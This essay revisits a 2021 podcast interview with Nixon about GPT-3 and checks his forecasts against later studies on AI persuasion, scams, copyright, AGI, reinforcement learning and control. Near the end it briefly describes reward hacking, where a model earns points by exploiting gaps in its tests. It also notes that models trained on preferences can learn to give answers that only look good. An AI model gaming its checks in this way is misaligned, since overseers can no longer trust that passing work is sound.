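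Nixon hoped for calibrated confidence, and the results have been mixed. GPT-4, OpenAI's successor to GPT-3, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after it had learned to predict text. Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards preferred answers, made the model a better assistant but less well calibrated, weakening some of the information users need about its uncertainty.

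### Persuasion and attention

Nixon fears most that people will optimise generated text for attention. Text that makes readers angry or insecure would spread and crowd out everything else. He compares this with recommendation systems, which in his view already amplify sides of us that we don't want to strengthen. He would like a browser extension that warns readers when a page is going to make them angry.

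Models have become very good at changing minds, at least in typed conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people in Britain to rate a policy proposal from 0 to 100, chat about it with a persuader, and rate it again. The persuader was either a human debater or a model such as GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6, and participants weren't told which. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the topics and could win up to £1,000.

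| Persuader | Shift in opinion, compared with a chat about something else |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| The best online workers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching with the AI that beat them | 9.7 points |
| AI | about 13 points |

The models won mainly by writing more. A debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while a model produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the models to human speed and length, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Under those limits, the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, this number was closely related to how far opinions moved, while the truth of the claims mattered much less. Participants' sense that the other side had made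 things up was almost unrelated to how much of what it wrote was false.

Among participants who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

The experiment doesn't test Nixon's fear directly. The researchers paid participants about £12 an hour to hold these conversations, so it can't show whether generated text wins attention from people who are free to look elsewhere. Participants exchanged 6.4 messages each way with the slowed-down models but only 4.7 with the coached debaters, who wrote at a similar pace, which hints that the models held their attention better. However, a conversation also ended if either side went silent for four minutes, so some of the debaters' conversations may have ended early for that reason.

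The models also didn't use anger or insecurity, since the researchers had told them to persuade with information. Nixon's browser extension would have let all of these conversations through. A calm message with thirty claims, some of them false, is harder to guard against than an angry one because nothing in it warns the reader.

Nixon may still be right to worry more about attention than about persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues note that online messages differ far more in how many people see them than in how strongly they persuade each person. A mediocre argument that a recommendation system shows to fifty million people might change more minds than a brilliant one that few people read.

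### Would better writing help scammers?

When Greenberg asks about scams, Nixon is less worried. He says email scammers want replies only from people who are likely to pay, and that a clumsy message filters out everyone else. Better-written messages would therefore not help present-day scammers.

He seems to have in mind the argument of *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012). Cormac Herley, a Microsoft researcher, found that 51% of the scam emails in an online collection mentioned Nigeria, although the country's name was already widely associated with scams. Sending the emails costs almost nothing, but someone has to carry on a long correspondence with each person who replies. Scammers lose money on people who write back, catch on after two weeks and never pay. An absurd story about West African millions keeps most of these people from replying at all.

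In an example with invented numbers, a crude email brings 20 replies, and 10 of those people pay $1,000 each. A polished email brings 200 replies, and 20 of those people pay.

| Email | Income | Profit if each reply costs $100 to handle | Profit if each reply costs $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude | $10,000 | $8,000 | $9,980 |
| Polished | $20,000 | $0 | $19,800 |

If handling each reply costs $100, Nixon is right, because the polished email attracts 180 people who never pay. Below about $56 per reply, the polished email is better.

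Herley's general rule is that answering everyone is profitable if the share of payers is greater than C/(G + C), where C is the loss on someone who doesn't pay and G is the net gain from someone who does. At $100 per reply, the threshold is 10%, which equals the share of payers among those who answer the polished email, so the profit is zero. At $1 per reply, the threshold is 0.1%. A model that writes the replies pushes C towards zero, and the scammer then has no reason to put anyone off.

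Herley recommends wasting scammers' time with fake victims, but cheap replies also weaken this defence. Twenty fake victims cost a scammer $2,000 at $100 each, but $20 at $1 each.

Some criminal groups are well placed to make this change. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 people who had worked in or around scam compounds in Southeast Asia, many of them trafficking victims. The compounds specialise in romance-baiting, in which a worker spends weeks building a friendship or romance by text message before a senior colleague talks the victim into a fake cryptocurrency investment. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff did nothing but find targets and win their trust, mostly by following scripts. They dropped poor prospects early because building trust takes so much labour, which is Herley's argument. The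 compounds already use language models, for instance to translate.

The researchers also tested whether a model could build trust itself. For a week, 22 participants exchanged messages with two partners they believed were human, though one was a model. They trusted the model more, and 46% went along with its request, compared with 18% for the human partner. If all 22 are counted, that is ten people against four, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Doing a chat partner a favour in a study is also very different from handing over one's savings. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that scammers will need people to build trust with their victims.

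Nixon expected two defences to hold. One was software that recognises generated text, which he described as in a race with the models. Greenberg had asked whether spam filters would still work if every message were unique. Romance-baiting is harder to filter than the spam he had in mind, because each message is harmless on its own. Gressel and colleagues tried three commercial safety filters on romance-baiting conversations, and the filters caught none of them. These filters look for harmful content rather than machine authorship, so the result does not test the detectors Nixon described, but such detectors would also miss the many scam messages that people still write.

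The other defence was to judge a message by its sender instead of its content. That should help against an email that falsely claims to come from your bank, but it helps much less against a scammer who spends weeks gaining your trust before mentioning money. Scammers buy social media profiles, often already set up with identity documents, for $70 to $100, and they move promising targets to encrypted apps, where the original platform's safeguards no longer apply.

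### Jobs and copyright

Nixon thought professional writers had little to fear yet. He expected them to become editors of generated drafts, and humans to stay involved for at least another five years and perhaps ten, which means until at least 2026 and perhaps 2031. Greenberg objected that ten years is not long for someone choosing a career. The early end of Nixon's range looks about right for fundraising by text. Hackenburg and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 and professional fundraisers, who cost £140 an hour, ask people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The fundraisers raised donations by about 7p per person, and the model, with no editor involved, by 21p. The experiment covered only typed conversations and small sums, and it doesn't show how many writers have lost work.

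Nixon's example of a copyright problem is a GPT model that reproduced code almost exactly from a public repository, without the licence that set the conditions for using it. He feared that a general rule against training on other people's text or code might stop the technology. That hasn't happened, and hundreds of millions of people now use chatbots every week. In a lawsuit by authors against the AI company Anthropic, a federal judge in California ruled in 2025 that training a model on books was fair use, but keeping a library of pirated copies was not. The authors hadn't claimed that the model reproduced their books for its users, so the ruling doesn't settle Nixon's example.

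The show notes on Clearer Thinking's site include a question about whether writers and programmers could opt out with something like robots.txt, a file that lists the parts of a site that web crawlers should avoid. The question doesn't come up in the transcript. Such a file would give them only partial control. Crawlers can ignore it, and it doesn't cover copies of their work on other sites. Programmers who publish their code on a site they don't own also can't edit that site's file.

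## Whether a model trained on human text can lead to general intelligence

Near the end of the interview, Greenberg asks what models like GPT-3 mean for artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most intellectual work at human level or above. Nixon thinks they are a smaller step towards AGI than they seem. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict human text, and a perfect predictor would write what people would have written. He expects even a model with hundreds of trillions of parameters to replicate human writing very well but struggle to surpass it.

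He contrasts this with AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which improved through self-play, or playing against copies of itself. The rules of Go determine who wins, so nobody has to judge each move. If AlphaGo tries a move that no professional would play and that move wins games, self-play makes AlphaGo more likely to play it again, whereas a program trained to predict professionals' moves would learn to avoid it.

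No rule determines which of two essays is better. If two copies of GPT-3 wrote competing essays about Kant, someone would still have to judge them. Nixon therefore thinks these models can't exceed human quality until researchers find an automatic way to evaluate text, though he expects them to find methods closer to self-play.

### Averaging out mistakes

Greenberg isn't convinced. He says a model trained on human judgments can smooth out the noise in them and can train on far more examples than anyone could see in a lifetime.

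Suppose eleven people answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each is right 70% of the time. The majority is right if at least six of them are, which has a probability of:

Σ C(11, k) × 0.7ᵏ × 0.3¹¹⁻ᵏ, for k from 6 to 11, or about 92%

Nobody in the group is that reliable. But if each person is right only 40% of the time, voting lowers accuracy, and adding voters lowers it further.

| People voting | Majority right, if each person is right 70% of the time | Majority right, if each person is right 40% of the time |
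|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 11 | 92% | 25% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 2% |

The votes also have to be independent. If all eleven people learned the answer from the same textbook, they will all be right or all be wrong, and the majority's accuracy falls back to 70%. Averaging removes the mistakes that people make separately but reinforces shared ones, such as the myth about broken mirrors.

A model trained on everyone's answers gets the benefit of a vote only if it runs at a low temperature, where it nearly always picks the most common answer. At a temperature of 1, it gives each answer about as often as people did, which is like asking one of the eleven at random.

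Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested this with chess. They trained small transformers to predict the next move in Lichess games between players rated below a set limit. The training data contained only the written moves, not the board or the rules. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500. Most of the gain came from a small number of positions. A weak player may make twenty sensible moves and then blunder, but different players blunder in different places, so the most popular move is often sound.

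A third model, trained on games by players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them. The researchers attribute this to less variety in the moves in its training games, which leaves fewer separate mistakes to cancel out. They also warn that their result is not evidence that a model can find solutions that a human expert could not.

Their mathematics also supports Greenberg's other point, about the number of examples. Suppose ten specialists answer multiple-choice questions with four options. Each knows a different one of ten fields and guesses in the other nine, for a score of 32.5%. On any question, one specialist knows the answer and the wrong guesses are spread over three options, so the right answer is the most common. With enough data, a model that learned from all ten and always chose the most common answer would score 100%.

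So a model isn't limited to what the best individual can do, and Nixon's first version of the claim is too strong. But every correct answer in the example came from someone who knew it. A model that only averages can combine what people know but not add to it.

Nixon grants that smoothing is somewhat useful, but replies with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between speed superintelligence, which does what people do but much faster, and quality superintelligence, which does it better. A model that writes like a very productive person, at an enormous scale, is superhuman only in speed. Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiment is a good example, since the models lost their lead over coached debaters once they had to write at human speed and length.

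### Training on its own answers

Nixon also describes how a model can learn from its own predictions. In what he calls the state of the art in computer vision, a network labels new photographs and trains on the ones it labels with high confidence. For example, it might keep a photograph it labels as a dog with 99% confidence and discard one at 40%.

Greenberg objects that this sounds circular, because the network is only being fed what it has already learned. Nixon answers that the new photographs widen the range of examples. A network may identify a dog with high confidence even though the dog is lying in an unusual position, and after training on that picture it can recognise other dogs in similar positions. To check that the network is improving, researchers test it on labelled images they have set aside.

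The method depends on the network's confidence matching its accuracy. Suppose the network adds 10,000 photographs to its training data, each labelled with 99% confidence. About 100 of the labels should be wrong, but if the network is right only 80% of the time, 2,000 are wrong, and the next version is trained on them as if they were correct. Testing on the images kept aside should reveal this, but people usually labelled those images, so measuring improvement still depends on human judgment. The problem is harder for text, because a model can be most confident about the myths that its training data repeats most often.

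### Answers a computer can check

Mathematics and programming offer something closer to Nixon's automatic judge. DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, drew attention to reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The model writes several attempts at a problem, and a program gives each attempt 1 point if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. For code, the program runs tests instead. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely and the failures less likely. Nobody has to grade the reasoning, so the model can reach the answer in a way that no person would choose.

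It is less clear whether this training teaches a model anything new. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after it. They gave each model many tries at every problem and counted a problem as solved if any try succeeded. Extra tries make at least one success more likely, as with Greenberg's second outputs.

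Here is an invented example with two problems.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Problem A, one try | 5% | 90% |
| Problem B, one try | 2% | 0% |
| Average, one try | 3.5% | 45% |
| Average, 256 tries | 99.7% | 50% |

The trained model looks far better on one try, but it has lost the ability to solve problem B.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. The trained models did better with one try, but the original models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of tries. With 128 tries at each problem in the Minerva set, the original version of a model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more than the trained version. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read the original model's solutions to the hardest school-level problems it had solved, and 24 of the 25 problems had at least one solution with sound reasoning. They concluded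 that the training had made the models better at finding solutions they could already reach, but had reduced the range of problems they could solve.

Training a model on solutions written by a stronger model added new patterns of reasoning, while the method with an automatic judge added none. Nixon would have expected the opposite, since training on another model's solutions is imitation.

However, drawing out an ability can have nearly the same practical effect as adding one. Someone who doesn't know the answer to a problem can't pick the one good solution out of 128, so a model that gets it right the first time is much more useful. Reliability also compounds in long tasks. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time has a 36% chance of completing twenty steps without a mistake, while one that is right half the time has almost no chance. A more reliable model can therefore finish long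 tasks that it almost never could before, which amounts to a new ability for anyone who needs the whole task done.

The models in the study were also fairly small, and the researchers suggest that longer training, or letting a model act and see the results over many turns, might achieve more. The question was still in dispute in June 2026, as the title of *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) shows. A curriculum here is a sequence of tasks that usually runs from easy to hard. A curriculum might help because a model that solves a problem once in a million tries will almost never earn a reward for it, so it has almost nothing to learn from. Practice on easier problems might raise its chances enough for it to start earning rewards.

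Even if Yue and colleagues are right, the limit they found is different from Nixon's. They found that training didn't take a model beyond what it could already produce given many tries, but those tries may include a proof that no person has ever written. If a program can verify the proof, the model can learn from it. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, goes further, arguing that AI systems should learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions, because human data can't teach them what no human knows. His argument is most convincing where the consequences are easy to measure, as with wins at Go. The quality of an essay about Kant is harder to measure.

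### Nixon's timelines, in 2021 and in 2026

Greenberg asks whether GPT-3 has changed Nixon's estimate of when AGI will arrive. Nixon says it has slowed some routes and sped up others. Routes that take the brain as a model or rely on systems that improve themselves, as AlphaGo did, have slowed because researchers turned to language models, which he thought human text would hold back. Routes that rely on scale and on learning from data without hand labeling have sped up. GPT-3 could attempt almost any language task, while systems trained by reinforcement learning were poor at transferring what they had learned. Nixon gives no dates, but he says the timeline for the general kind of intelligence that GPT-3 suggested "certainly has sped up".

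In early 2026 he told Manifold that AGI had existed since June 2022, when he used Anthropic's Claude. By "general" he means that a system isn't confined to one task, unlike the image networks of the 2010s, which needed new data and new training for each job. That use of the word is reasonable, but it sets a much lower bar than doing most intellectual work at human level. By the higher standard, his own examples count against his claim, because he says in the same interview that AI can't do what a theoretical physicist can and keeps making silly mistakes. Lists of what AI can't do tend to go out of date quickly, so his examples are better evidence of how low a bar his definition sets than of how far the technology has to go.

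Nixon still separates speed from quality. He says AI is already a speed superintelligence because it can write 500 books in five minutes. A program he built has generated 10,000 books, but it doesn't impress him much, since there were already more books than he had time to read. He expects progress in quality to be limited, and he doubts that AI systems will soon enter a rapid loop in which each version builds a better one. The interviewer asks when the AGI that most people imagine will arrive, but Nixon won't give a date and says such terms mislead people. He also thinks much of the economy could be automated but won't be, because of regulation, public fear and organisations that have little reason to change.

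The condition Nixon set in 2021 has since become the basis of Infinity, a company he founded that builds AI agents to do research. He says that once you have a measure of success, you can train a system to do well on it. A proof is correct or incorrect, a simulation can estimate how fast a plane will fly, and a laboratory can measure how well an antibody binds to a tumour. He says one of Infinity's agents discovered a better way to combine the predictions of several models, after comparing it with tens of thousands of other ideas, but the company had not yet published this result when he described it.

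Mathematics is the best place to look for AI that goes beyond human text, and Nixon takes AI discoveries there to be common knowledge, but it matters how someone checked the proof. A computer can verify a proof written in a formal language, provided that the formal statement expresses the theorem. If the proof is in ordinary prose, a mathematician has to go through it before anyone can accept a model's claim to have solved the problem.

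Steve Hsu, the physicist who hosts Manifold, remarks that Infinity sounds close to building AI that can improve itself. Nixon replies that the greater danger is letting people die of cancers that AI could help cure. That is a reason to go ahead, but it doesn't answer Hsu. If agents can find better ways to train models by testing tens of thousands of ideas against a measure, Nixon needs a reason to think the process will stay slow. In the interview, he mostly points to the limits of current systems.

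### Could anyone control it?

In his last question to Nixon, Greenberg asks whether this would be a desirable way to build AGI, since GPT-3 is hard to control and sometimes produces text he didn't want.

Nixon expects developers to automate curation. A model might generate fifty replies, a second model would pick the three best, and the first would then train on those. If enough companies recorded which outputs their users accepted, they could train the second model on those records. He also expects developers to write prompts that tell a model which human values to respect, and to block offensive or damaging outputs with classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories. OpenAI's classifiers were already blocking some of these outputs.

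OpenAI was already doing something close to the automated curation by 2020, when its researchers trained language models to write summaries that people preferred. People compared pairs of summaries, a second model learned to predict their choices, and the researchers trained the language model to write summaries that the second model scored highly. Developers later used the same approach to turn language models into assistants that follow instructions, which GPT-3 often fails to do in this episode. Nixon was right about where the research was heading, but it was further along than his answer suggests.

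Training on preferences depends on human judgment again, including its weaknesses. People can often recognise a good answer that they couldn't have written, so this training can take a model further than imitation can. But people also reward answers that only look good. Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment could barely tell which persuaders were making things up, so training on the preferences of people like them would do little to stop a model from making things up.

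Replacing the judge with a program has the opposite problem, because the program checks the result and ignores how the model got it. A model that earns a point whenever its code passes the tests can also earn it by exploiting a gap in the tests. Nixon thinks developers must remove people from the loop to go beyond human quality, but the more they do so, the more they rely on the measure to capture everything they care about.

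Nixon also points out that developers have lost much of their control over what a model learns, and that it is hard to see what a model has learned by looking inside it. Researchers used to assemble a training set for each task, but GPT-3's successors train on whatever an automated process can collect from the web, and he expects them eventually to find new data for themselves. Both problems weaken the remedies he proposes, because a developer can write a classifier for offensive language, a known problem, but not for a habit that nobody knows the model has picked up.

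At Google, Nixon researched a related safety problem, calibration. He told Manifold that he did this work partly to prevent accidents in situations unlike those a system was trained on. A system that can detect when it is likely to be wrong could stop and request help. The work also persuaded him that AI was less capable than people who fear an apocalypse believe, and he now expects heart disease, cancer and ageing to kill far more people than AI will.

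That is somewhat reassuring about quality superintelligence, but less so about speed superintelligence, which Nixon says we already have. Writing 500 bad books in five minutes is harmless, but a program that can run code or send messages at that rate could do a lot of damage before anyone noticed, even if a person could have thought of everything it did.
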